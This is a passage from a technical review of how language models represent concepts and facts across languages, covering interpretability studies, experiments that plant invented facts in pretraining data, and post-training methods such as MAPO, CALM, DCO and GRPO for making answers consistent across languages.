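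For each neuron, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's top predictions on each prompt. Then they measured how well that contribution separated prompts in one language, such as Arabic, from the rest. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that the neuron contributes more on a random Arabic prompt than on a random prompt in another language. A neuron that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that separates the prompts perfectly scores 1, or 0 if it always contributes less on the Arabic prompts.

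A neuron in layer 16 was more active on all nine "hot" prompts, one in each language, than on any of the other 45. Another, in layer 14, was more active on all 18 prompts about temperature than on any of the other 36. Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished a language, and tens distinguished a word or a quality such as size or speed. The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, the quality neurons were only in the middle layers, and the language neurons were throughout the model, with a large peak at the end. Some of the language neurons may have passed the threshold by chance, because there were only six prompts per language, but their positions fit the three-stage account well.

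*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* investigated why models sometimes switch languages mid-answer and found a similar division. One internal process kept the model in the intended language, and another represented the meaning.

But the replication is incomplete. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for "opposite" that was active across all the prompts, and none that controlled the output language by itself. Llama may spread these functions over many neurons, which a transcoder can combine into one feature. Arora and colleagues also did not repeat Anthropic's swaps on this task. Their results show that Llama has internal activity for "hot" that is common to nine languages, but not that replacing it with "small" would change the answer in all nine.

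### Whether models think in English

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) found further evidence for an English bias. When they altered a model's internal activity to push it toward a topic, patterns computed from English text often worked better than patterns computed from text in the prompt's language.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses the logit lens to track a model's predictions layer by layer. In its English-to-Nynorsk runs (Nynorsk is a written form of Norwegian), English function words such as "the" had a probability of about 1% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. In the English-to-Russian runs, the probability of Cyrillic letters was no more than 10% up to layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. The model appears to move first toward English and other common languages in the Latin script, and only later toward the output language. But some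 of the English may come from the task, since English was one of the two languages in these runs.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared several ways of reading the middle layers on tasks where English was neither the source nor the target language. The ordinary logit lens assigned English a higher probability than the other methods did. A tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, and a statistical classifier applied directly to the vectors both assigned more probability to the languages of the task.

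Each of these methods affects its own results, so the percentage of English measured in the middle layers depends partly on the method. The logit lens applies the model's final step to vectors from layers that step was not designed for. The tuned lens learns its corrections from the model's final predictions, so it may show the final language too early.

The shift to English also depends on the model. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than two Japanese-focused models. The paper treats these readings as suggestive, since the logit lens shows which words a vector resembles but cannot show what the model does with that vector.

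### Five languages, then four without English

If shared concepts were English ones, a model trained without English should not develop them. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models. Four of these had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. Another model was trained without English, and each of the other four languages made up 25% of its text.

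They trained a transcoder for each model and scored its features by how evenly they were active across languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active text samples that are in language $l$, and there are $L$ languages, the score is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}p_l\log p_l$$

This is the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Take a feature that is active in 100 samples drawn evenly from English and French. If all 100 are English, the score is 0. If 50 are English and 50 French, it is 1. If 80 are English and 20 French, it is

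$$-\frac{0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2}{\log 2}=0.72$$

A fairly high score is therefore compatible with a strong preference for one language. The score also doesn't depend on meaning, so a feature that responds to commas could score close to 1. Such features could raise a layer's average, because Harrasse and colleagues gave more weight to features that are active often.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again toward the end. The model without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model that Harrasse and colleagues did not train, also had it. Smaller models with only four layers did not, which suggests that a model needs a certain depth before the three stages separate.

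English is therefore not necessary for a shared concept space, meaning internal representations that stand for the same thing in any language, but it does affect that space. As the proportion of English in training rose, the overlap between other languages' features and those of English rose from 77% to 84%. This is compatible with the finding of Wendler and colleagues, who studied a model trained mostly on English. It is too strong to say that models "think in English", but a model trained mostly on English text may well represent shared concepts in a way that favors English.

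The same tools gave some clues about why performance still differs between languages. The tokenizer cut many Arabic words into small fragments, although its developers had trained it on equal amounts of each language, and the first layers, up to layer 3, had to reassemble them. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the last layers, where they could also switch the output language by replacing a few features. The weak points in these models seem to be the first and last layers, which handle input and output in a particular language.

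These are small models, and the larger version of Apertus has about 400 times as many parameters. Much larger models may have mechanisms that don't appear at this size.

### Replacing a skirt with a mill

A feature that is active in five languages might still have no effect on the model's answer. Concept patching, which Clément Dumas and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this by moving a concept between runs of the model that have no language in common.

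In an example from *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026), a model translates the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The researchers record the vectors at the last token of that word in each run, from a chosen layer onward, and average them across the runs. They then ask the model to translate "seelik", the Estonian word for "skirt", into French, but overwrite the vectors at "seelik" with the averaged ones for "mill". The model answers "moulin", the French word for "mill", instead of "jupe", the French word for "skirt".

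The average came from runs in Spanish, English, Polish and Russian, so it could not have supplied the French word. It must have carried the concept in a form that the model could express in French.

Körner and colleagues used this method to find out when shared concepts emerge. They tested 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B saved during training, using 256 pairs of unrelated nouns. Even early in training, the patched runs produced the intended word about as often as ordinary translation did, or more often, for most pairs of languages. The model therefore doesn't seem to learn each language separately and connect them later.

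How well a language connected to the shared space depended on its share of the training text. Even without patching, the model mostly failed to translate to or from Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training text. Cantonese was missing too, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it is similar to Mandarin. Languages with small shares, such as Estonian and Finnish, improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers introduced translations between many languages instead of mainly to and from English. The developers also added more high-quality text then, so the translations may not be the only reason.

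Körner and colleagues read the answers and found that some of the gains from patching came from changes in how the model handled particular words. In ordinary runs, the model often copied a French word that also exists in English, such as "coin", which means "corner" in French. Patching could make it translate such words, or choose another sense of an ambiguous word. Both changes can raise the score without improving the model's knowledge of French.

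The test also covers only single nouns. Words like "the" and "of" often have separate representations in each language. A shared concept of a mill doesn't guarantee shared facts about mills, because models with shared concepts can still fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another.

### Verb endings in 29 languages

Grammar is a harder case than nouns, because languages differ in what they express. Spanish verbs change with the subject ("yo hablo", "ella habla"), Swedish verbs don't, and English verbs change only for "he", "she" or "it" in the present tense. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use the same components to choose verb endings in 29 languages, 24 of which change their verbs in the cases tested. It covers models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

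They concentrated on attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. One head might, for example, carry information about the pronoun to the position where the model has to predict the verb ending. To find the important heads, the researchers ran the same prompt with two pronouns, such as "ella" and "yo", and copied the output of one head at a time from the "ella" run into the "yo" run. They measured the effect as

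$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{yo}}}{\Delta_{\text{ella}}-\Delta_{\text{yo}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's score for the ending "-a" minus its score for "-o". Suppose $\Delta$ is 3 with "ella" and −2 with "yo". If copying one head raises it from −2 to −1, that head has recovered 1/5, or 20%, of the difference.

This produced a map of the important heads for each language and model. Languages that change their verbs to match the subject had clearly similar maps, even when they weren't closely related. Their maps were much less similar to those of languages that don't change their verbs. English was in between, with a map closer to those of languages like Spanish when the comparison involved "he speaks" than when the verb stayed the same, as with "I speak" and "you speak".

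The heads that mattered in two languages also had similar functions in both. In languages whose verbs change form, the most important heads directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the other languages.

Sharing therefore depends on whether two languages require the same operation. Someone who understands how a model chooses verb endings in Spanish can expect some of that to hold in Russian, but has little reason to expect it to hold in Chinese. Gidi and colleagues used a fixed exercise format and kept only the prompts where the model chose the right ending, so their maps may not explain why a model makes mistakes in ordinary sentences.

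### Feature labels in English, Russian and Serbian

All of this work requires deciding what a feature or neuron stands for. Models have too many features for people to label them all, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts where a feature is most active and write a short description, such as "Olympic athletes". An auditor may then rely on that label without checking the feature in another language.

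In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested these labels on Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. If a feature responds to a sentence in one alphabet and not in the other, the cause can't be a difference in meaning or a bad translation.

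He first compared the complete sets of active features, measuring overlap as the number active in both sentences divided by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activated 15 features, sentences with the same meaning would share about eight and unrelated ones three or four. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which again fits a shared middle stage.

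For the test of the labels, Karne selected features that had a label describing content and that were active for both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one. He then counted how often they were inactive for other versions of the same sentence:

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
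| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In the deeper of the two layers, the features missed the Cyrillic sentences nearly five times as often as the reworded English ones. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but inactive for the Cyrillic Serbian version. Nobody could have predicted this from the label. Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the four forms in training text, so the results fall in the order we would expect if features work best on the forms the model has seen most.

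The gap between English and Serbian comes partly from how Karne chose the features. He required them to be active in English and Russian, which made misses in those languages less likely. That requirement doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, where the features missed 1.35 times as many Cyrillic sentences as Latin ones at layer 53.

A miss also doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the skier. A more general feature may have become active instead, and Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence. But an auditor who monitors a single feature, such as one labeled "violent content", would still miss the Cyrillic text. Before relying on such a feature in a given language, the auditor should run translated sentences with known content through the model and count how often the feature is active.

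## Finding out in training why facts stay in one language

A model that is right about Casals's birthplace in both English and Swahili may have learned the fact separately in each language. To rule this out, a researcher has to know how often the fact appeared in each language during training. The developers of most models don't publish the training text, so tests of the finished model can't rule out separate learning.

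Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, ran into this problem with 15 models, all of which did better on the MMLU exam in English than in French, German, Spanish or Italian. To get around it, they put the question and each answer option into randomly chosen languages, a format unlikely to appear in training data. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 69%. Part of that drop comes from the format, because the models tended to avoid any option whose language differed from the rest. When only a wrong option was in another language, they scored higher than on the English exam.

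In a more controlled test, Chua and colleagues trained models further on English text about invented authors. The models answered questions about those authors best in English. This shows that facts added after pretraining stay mostly in one language, but it doesn't show whether facts learned during pretraining do too.

### Counting and deleting real facts

A few developers do publish their training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,197 facts in 12 languages to test OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at many points in its training. For each fact, they counted the training documents that contained both its subject and its answer. The model's chance of recalling a fact rose steadily with the logarithm of that count (correlation 0.93).

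In Korean, one rule predicted that the model would know a fact whenever at least 402 documents mentioned it, and the rule was right 80% of the time. But the model also knew 238 facts below that threshold, and Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English. Many of them involved continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so some may be lucky guesses. Counting documents is also unreliable for languages that share a script, since "France" and "Paris" look the same in French and English. The researchers acknowledge that finding the cause requires changing the training text.

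Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, did this with 500 real facts. They continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of the facts. When tested in Persian with five answer choices, the model failed on a large majority of the facts it knew in English. Facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly transferred.

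Transfer looked much better when the wrong options were chosen at random, because a Persian name is enough to make an Iranian city the likely birthplace. That clue no longer helped when all the options were Iranian cities.

### Planting 2,048 invented facts

Deleting real facts shows that few carry over between languages, but it doesn't measure how much an English document helps a model answer a question in Persian. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) measured this by inventing 2,048 facts (for example, that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks) and adding them to the pretraining text at known rates. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents in each language, such as advertisements and forum replies, and separate multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of it. The Arabic and Russian versions spelled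 the invented names in their own scripts, so the names shared no tokens with the English ones.

The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. Each fact had 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures (documents that state or imply it) in the first language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the second, with a different combination for each group. The researchers then pretrained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in the two languages. The smaller models had 360 million parameters and about 7 billion training tokens, and the larger ones had 7 billion parameters and about 140 billion tokens.

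Suppose each English exposure raises a model's accuracy on the English questions by $\beta_A$, and each Arabic exposure raises it by $\beta_B$. A fact with $N_A$ English and $N_B$ Arabic exposures then has an expected accuracy of

$$\text{acc}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B$$

where $\alpha$ is the accuracy that the formula predicts without any exposures. The researchers find the three constants by fitting this formula to the results for all 2,048 facts. One Arabic exposure has the same effect as $x$ English exposures when $\beta_A x=\beta_B$, so $x=\beta_B/\beta_A$. The score is this value as a percentage:

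$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

The score is 100% when a document in the other language is as useful as one in the language of the question, and 0% when it is useless. A model that learns all facts faster has higher $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, which leaves the score unchanged.

For the small English–Arabic model, $\beta_A$ was 0.000490 and $\beta_B$ was 0.00000312. On these figures, 1,000 English exposures add 49 percentage points to accuracy in English, and 1,000 Arabic exposures add 0.3 points. The score is 100 × 0.00000312 / 0.000490 = 0.64%, so it takes about 157 Arabic documents to match the effect of one English document. Averaging this with the score for the opposite direction gives an overall score of 0.9%.

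The small English–Russian model scored 1.9%, and the large English–Arabic model scored 5.9%. These scores are all low, but the differences between them mean little because each score comes from a single training run and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%.

The formula also assumes that every exposure helps equally, but accuracy rises steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levels off near 1,000. Gaber and colleagues tried a curved formula that fits the results better. It gave 0.15% for the small English–Arabic model and 0.09% for the large one, so there is no firm evidence here that larger models share more. The researchers still prefer the straight-line formula because the curved one can't cleanly separate the value of a foreign exposure from the shape of the curve.

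### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar, subject matter and how the tokenizer splits words. Any of these differences might keep facts in one language. To remove them all, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and on a copy of English in which every token had a different number. If "cello" were token 500 in the original, it would be token 66,036 in the copy, and nothing in the text would indicate that the two were the same word.

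The score was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one, both effectively zero. It stayed near zero, at −0.1%, when both copies used the same documents apart from the invented facts. Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep facts in one language, even when the two languages are otherwise identical.

The researchers then varied how much the copies had in common. A model first represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers it learns in training (960 in the small model). Tying 20% of an embedding means "cello" has the same 192 numbers in both copies, while the other 768 can differ.

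| Relation between the two copies | Score |
|---|---|
| No shared tokens | −2.6% |
| 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| 90% of each embedding tied | 95.8% |
| Identical embeddings at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |
| The commonest 2% of tokens shared outright | 59.9% |
| Same token numbers, but with different meanings | −2.6% |

The high scores with tied embeddings show that the test can detect sharing when it exists. Sharing rose sharply between 20% and 50%. Starting with identical embeddings was less effective than tying them, because training moved the matching embeddings apart. Their average similarity was still 0.94 at the end, where 1 means identical, but the score was about 20 points lower than with fully tied embeddings.

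The last row of the table shows that reusing the same token numbers is not enough. If token 500 means "cello" in one copy and "Tuesday" in the other, the model gains nothing from the overlap.

### Writing Arabic with English tokens

For real languages, the researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary but kept the Arabic grammar and word order. An Arabic sentence meaning "The small boy used a dictionary" became "used the boy the small dictionary". When two Arabic words had the same translation, they added a number to tell them apart, such as "dog" and "dog1", which kept the process reversible. They spelled words missing from the dictionary, 0.3% of the text, in Latin letters.

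| Form of the second language | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tokens | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Word-by-word translation | 12.6% | 23.3% |
| Word-by-word translation with a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Latin spelling only | −0.3% | not reported |

The shuffled dictionary test shows that shared tokens without shared meaning don't explain the gain. The Latin spelling test rules out the script as the cause and suggests that similar-looking names alone don't help. The Arabic training text was machine-translated from English, which might have made the texts in the two languages unusually alike, but the Russian text was not, and the gain there was larger. In the large English–Arabic model, translation raised the score from 5.9% to 12.5%.

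The choice of invented facts is unlikely to explain the gain in the small Arabic model, since the gain's 95% confidence interval runs from 7.5 to 16.1 points, but that interval doesn't account for differences between training runs. The curved formula gives a score with translation of only 0.49%, which would make 1,000 exposures in one language equivalent to about five in the other. The order of the results is more reliable than any of the percentages.

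Even at 12.6%, an exposure in the other language is worth about an eighth of one in the same language. Separate tokens therefore cause part of the problem in real languages, but most of it remains when they are removed. Gaber and colleagues suspect that flaws in their dictionary and the remaining differences between the languages explain the rest, but haven't tested which matters more. Sharing only part of each embedding also worked much less well than it did with the copies of English. Tying half of each embedding to its English counterpart gave 1.7%, and tying 90% gave 9.6%.

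The method has practical drawbacks. Arabic text needs about 30% more tokens, which slows answers. The user must also choose the output language in advance, because the model can't distinguish Arabic written in English tokens from English. Nobody has shown how many languages could share one set of tokens this way.

### Why mixing and alignment barely helped

Gaber and colleagues also tried two less drastic remedies on the small English–Arabic model. First, they replaced some words in the training text with their translations, so that both languages appeared in one sentence. They tried different amounts, up to half the words in 60% of the documents, and the best score was 2.2%. Second, they added a penalty to the loss whenever the model's internal activity differed between matching passages in the two languages, and the best score was 2.5%. Neither score is distinguishable from the original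 0.9%.

Heavy word mixing did raise the score in the copies of English, to 71.8%. In those copies, each token has an exact counterpart, and a swap leaves the rest of the sentence intact. An Arabic word may correspond to several English words, or to different ones in different contexts, and Arabic word order is also different. These differences probably explain why mixing failed in Arabic, although the experiment doesn't prove it.

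The penalty probably failed because it was too coarse. The researchers had paired documents but no matched sentences, so they assumed passages at the same relative position had the same meaning. They compared summaries of the model's activity over each whole passage. A model can reduce that penalty by representing both passages as being about cookery, without connecting the two spellings of "Arqous".

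Chua and colleagues had more success training on mixed-language text after pretraining, which improved one model's accuracy on their mixed exam by about three points. This is compatible with the failure in pretraining, because their models were already fluent in the languages concerned and some of the gain may come from adapting to mixed text.

Adding translations may not help either. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that artificially generated parallel text can fail to connect what a model learns in two forms, even when the model learns the parallel text easily. They also found that early multilingual learning in small models was almost entirely compartmentalized, meaning that what a model learned in one language didn't help in another.

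### Shared concepts and unshared facts

These results are compatible with the evidence that models represent "hot" or "mill" in much the same way in many languages, because sharing a fact across languages requires something different from sharing a concept. "Mill" and its Spanish equivalent "molino" appear in a great many similar contexts, from which a model can learn to treat them alike. To use an English fact about Arqous in Arabic, the model has to connect the Arabic spelling of the name to information it learned with the English spelling. Shared concepts of spices and celery don't connect the two spellings.

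Several findings support this explanation. The small English–Arabic model predicted English text better than a model trained on the English half alone, so the Arabic text helped, though apparently not with facts. The embeddings for the two copies of English had a similar overall arrangement, like two maps of one city drawn at different angles. A single mathematical transformation aligned many matching tokens, but without it their average similarity was only 0.01. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that OLMo's internal representations of some rare facts grew closer to the English ones during training, yet the model never learned to recall those facts.

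In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation. They trained tiny models, with about 2 million parameters, on the dates and places of birth and death of invented people, written in two artificial languages. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The models kept the languages apart when the language was both easy to recognize and a useful clue to the answer, as when Spanish texts mention mostly Spanish cities. Such a model learns early in training to use the language as a shortcut, and it comes to represent the same fact differently in each language.

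The copies of English show that this can't be the whole explanation. When both copies used the same documents, the language gave no clue to the content, but the facts still stayed separate. Names, cities and years looked the same in both artificial languages, but not in the two copies of English. Perhaps shared tokens make a connection possible, and the balance of the data determines whether training uses it. This would fit both sets of results, but it is conjecture until someone varies the two factors together.

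Another conjecture is that models retrieve facts about a name before the middle layers, where shared concepts are most common, so the shared representation comes too late to help. None of these experiments tested this. Gaber and colleagues compared embeddings, and only in the copies of English, so it is unknown whether their English–Arabic models had shared concepts in the middle layers. A more direct test would be to plant facts in a model and then look for shared concepts in the same model.

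### How far this applies to frontier models

The two-language models differ from the largest commercial ones in ways that probably make sharing facts between languages harder. Even the larger model was trained on less than a hundredth as many tokens as Apertus, which used 15 trillion. The researchers also ensured that no document appeared in both English and Arabic, whereas ordinary web text contains millions of accidental translations.

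Training text also rarely contains equal amounts of two languages. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) reports that models shared more between copies of English when one copy dominated the training text. The effect was less clear for English and French.

A model with a low score can also have fairly good recall. At 5.9%, 1,000 exposures in one language would count as 59 in the other, which is enough to raise accuracy considerably on the steep part of the learning curve. This is one reason the score can't be compared directly with the 65% of known facts that Gemini 2.0 Pro recalled in other languages. Another is that Gemini had also gone through post-training.

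Some results from larger models fit the token explanation. Bandarkar and colleagues found that recall is better between languages with the same script. Blum and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found that the models' answers were more consistent with their English answers in languages that share more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But languages with many tokens in common tend to be alike in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the cause. It is reasonable to conclude that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee shared facts and that separate tokens can stop facts from being shared across languages. Nobody knows how much of a frontier model's inconsistency comes from its tokens.

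A developer with access to pretraining can investigate why facts stay in one language by planting invented facts in the training data. A run with the 360-million-parameter model took about 24 GPU-hours (hours of work by one training chip), so it is practical to try several tokenizers or data mixtures at that size. The 7-billion-parameter runs took 12,000 to 15,000 GPU-hours each. With 2,048 facts, one run is enough to detect a large improvement, but a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

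## Making a model give the same facts in every language

When a model answers the same question with "El Vendrell" in English and "Barcelona" in Swahili, its developer can try to fix the Swahili answer by changing the prompt, by changing the model's internal activity while it runs (steering), or by adjusting its parameters through further post-training. Anyone can change the prompt, even for a commercial model, but steering and post-training require access to the parameters. Changing the tokenizer or the pretraining text might address the cause, but few developers can afford to pretrain a model again.

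### Translating the question into English

In the best-known prompt method, the model translates the Swahili question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. The final answer can therefore contain only what the model can recall in English, and both translations can add errors.

Beibitkhan tried this in Kazakh and Mongolian. The five models trained mainly on English scored about one point lower than when they answered directly. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. With only 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance. The answers also became about 40% shorter.

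Translating questions can make a model's answers less accurate when the subject is better documented in the original language. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) used Google's translation service to translate factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests into English. All four of their main models did worse on the translated Chinese and Korean questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell from 78% to 68% on the Korean ones. On the Arabic questions, two models lost 5 or 6 points and two gained 4 or 5. Some of the losses may come from bad translations of local terms. Telling Gemini to think in Korean about the English versions of the Korean questions recovered less than 2 of the 10 points.

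Translating into English is therefore reasonable for a chemistry question in Kazakh, but risky for a question about Korean tenancy law.

### Adding the English name

A smaller change is to leave the question in its own language and help the model recognize the name in it. Liu and colleagues, who had studied how name translation relates to recall, tested two ways to do this. One replaces the name with its English form. The other keeps the original name and adds the English form in parentheses, so "Казальс" in a Russian question becomes "Казальс (Casals)".

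Adding the name worked better than replacing it in all 12 models. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, average accuracy across 17 languages rose from 73% to 76%. In OLMo 13B, which was trained mostly on English text, accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and consistency, counting only correct answers, rose from 39% to 55%. Liu and colleagues report these OLMo gains as 32% and 44%, which are relative increases.

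Gains in everyday use will probably be smaller. The dataset supplied the correct English name for every question, but in practice a program has to find the name and translate it. Many of the facts were also well known, such as the capital of France, and supplying names helped only a little with the more obscure facts that Bandarkar and colleagues tested.

### Shifting internal activity toward English

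INCLINE, the method in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention* (2024), changes the model's vectors instead of its prompt. Researchers first run the model on matching sentences in English and another language, such as Swahili, and record its vectors. For each layer, they then fit a matrix that turns the Swahili vectors into approximations of the English ones. When a user asks a question in Swahili, these matrices are used to shift the model's vectors toward the English ones as it runs. Researchers set the strength of the shift with a single number, which they choose for each language and task by testing values on questions with known answers.

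The method assumes that the model recalls more facts from English-like vectors, which is plausible for a model trained mostly on English. But a slightly wrong matrix can damage the other information in a vector.

### One question, three training signals

Post-training makes a lasting change. Two of the main methods, MAPO and CALM, can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. For a question $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

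$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\rho(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\rho(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's grows compared with the same ratio in the original model. DPO doesn't determine which answer to choose, and the methods differ in how they choose it.

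Suppose a model gives these probabilities for Casals's birthplace:

| Language | El Vendrell | Barcelona | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Swahili | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Korean | 30% | 40% | 30% |

*MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give the same answer in other languages as in English. In a simplified version for factual questions, the model is trained to choose "El Vendrell" over "Barcelona" in Swahili and Korean, while its English answer stays the same. She, Zou and colleagues designed the original method for reasoning, using a translation model to score how well an answer in another language agreed with the English one. They reported gains of 6 to 16 points on three mathematics tests.

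Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, sample a model's answers in several languages, choose the most common one and translate it into the languages where the model answered differently. They argue that aligning everything with English wastes what the model has learned from other languages. In this example, however, the model answers "Barcelona" in two of the three languages, so CALM trains it to replace its correct English answer with the wrong one.

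Direct consistency optimization (DCO), from Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, doesn't pick a winner. It combines the probabilities of all the candidates. For English and Swahili, the targets are

$$p^{*}_{en}(y)\propto p_{en}(y)\,p_{sw}(y)^{s_{en}},\qquad p^{*}_{sw}(y)\propto p_{sw}(y)\,p_{en}(y)^{s_{sw}}$$

where $p_{en}$ and $p_{sw}$ are the original model's probabilities, and the sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The exponents $s_{en}$ and $s_{sw}$ determine how much each language is influenced by the other. If both are 1, the two languages have the same target. For El Vendrell the product is 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245, for Barcelona 0.09 and for Madrid 0.02. Rescaled, these become 69%, 25% and 6%. The English probabilities barely move, while in Swahili El Vendrell overtakes Barcelona.

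The correct answer wins here because the model is more confident in English. Models are often more confident when they are right. On MMMLU questions, Qwen2.5-14B spread its probability much more widely when it was wrong than when it was right. But if the model gave Barcelona 80% in Swahili and the other two towns 10% each, the target for Barcelona would be 67% in both languages, and DCO would train the model to give the wrong answer in English too.

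### Protecting the stronger language

The exponents can prevent this in English. With $s_{en}=0.1$ and $s_{sw}=10$, the English target in the original example stays at about 70% for El Vendrell, while the Swahili target rises to almost 100%.

Liu and colleagues tested such settings on MMMLU in English and Swahili:

| Setting | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy | RankC (49.4 before) |
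|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| English protected | about 0 | +4.2 | 56.6 |
| Swahili protected | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |

The setting with the highest consistency had the lowest accuracy. A developer who chose by RankC alone, which measures agreement between rankings, would pick the model that had lost nearly 12 points in English. Protecting English makes sense only where the model is more accurate in English, so the developer should check accuracy in both languages before setting the exponents.

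### Rewarding correct answers in 12 languages

MAPO, CALM and DCO don't need to know the correct answers. Von Rad and colleagues did use correct answers, from their PolyFact dataset, in a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each four-option question, the model writes an answer in each of 12 languages, and repeats this eight times. The reward for each round is

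$$R=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}r_\ell+b$$

where $r_\ell$ is 1 for the correct option in language $\ell$, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for text that matches none of the options. The bonus $b$ is 1 if all 12 answers are correct and 0 otherwise. A round with "El Vendrell" in 11 languages and "Barcelona" in Swahili earns 11 points. If the Swahili answer is correct too, the round earns 13.

GRPO makes answers more probable if they score above their group's average and less probable if they score below it. Each group normally contains answers in a single language, but Von Rad and colleagues pooled the answers in all 12 languages into one group for each fact. If all the answers in a group score the same, that fact has no effect on training, so training concentrates on facts that the model gets right only some of the time or only in some languages.

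### Four methods on the same questions

The original papers used different models, languages and tests, so their results are hard to compare. In September 2026, Qi and colleagues ran INCLINE, MAPO, CALM and DCO on three models under the same conditions, using three benchmarks for both training and testing. BMLAMA contains factual questions in 17 languages, such as where Charles II of Spain was born, each with a list of named candidates. MMMLU and XCSQA have lettered options, and XCSQA tests common sense in 16 languages. Qi and colleagues also used GeoMLAMA and BLEnD to check for side effects on questions whose answers depend on culture.

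They trained each model either on English and one other language at a time, or on all the languages jointly. INCLINE works only with pairs of languages, and CALM needs more than two. The table gives the changes in RankC on BMLAMA, in points. The results are from joint training for every method except INCLINE.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 39.0 | 35.2 | 41.9 |
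| INCLINE | −3.2 | −0.7 | −15.7 |
| CALM | +2.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| MAPO | +21.0 | +2.1 | +11.6 |
| DCO | +15.6 | +20.4 | +12.9 |

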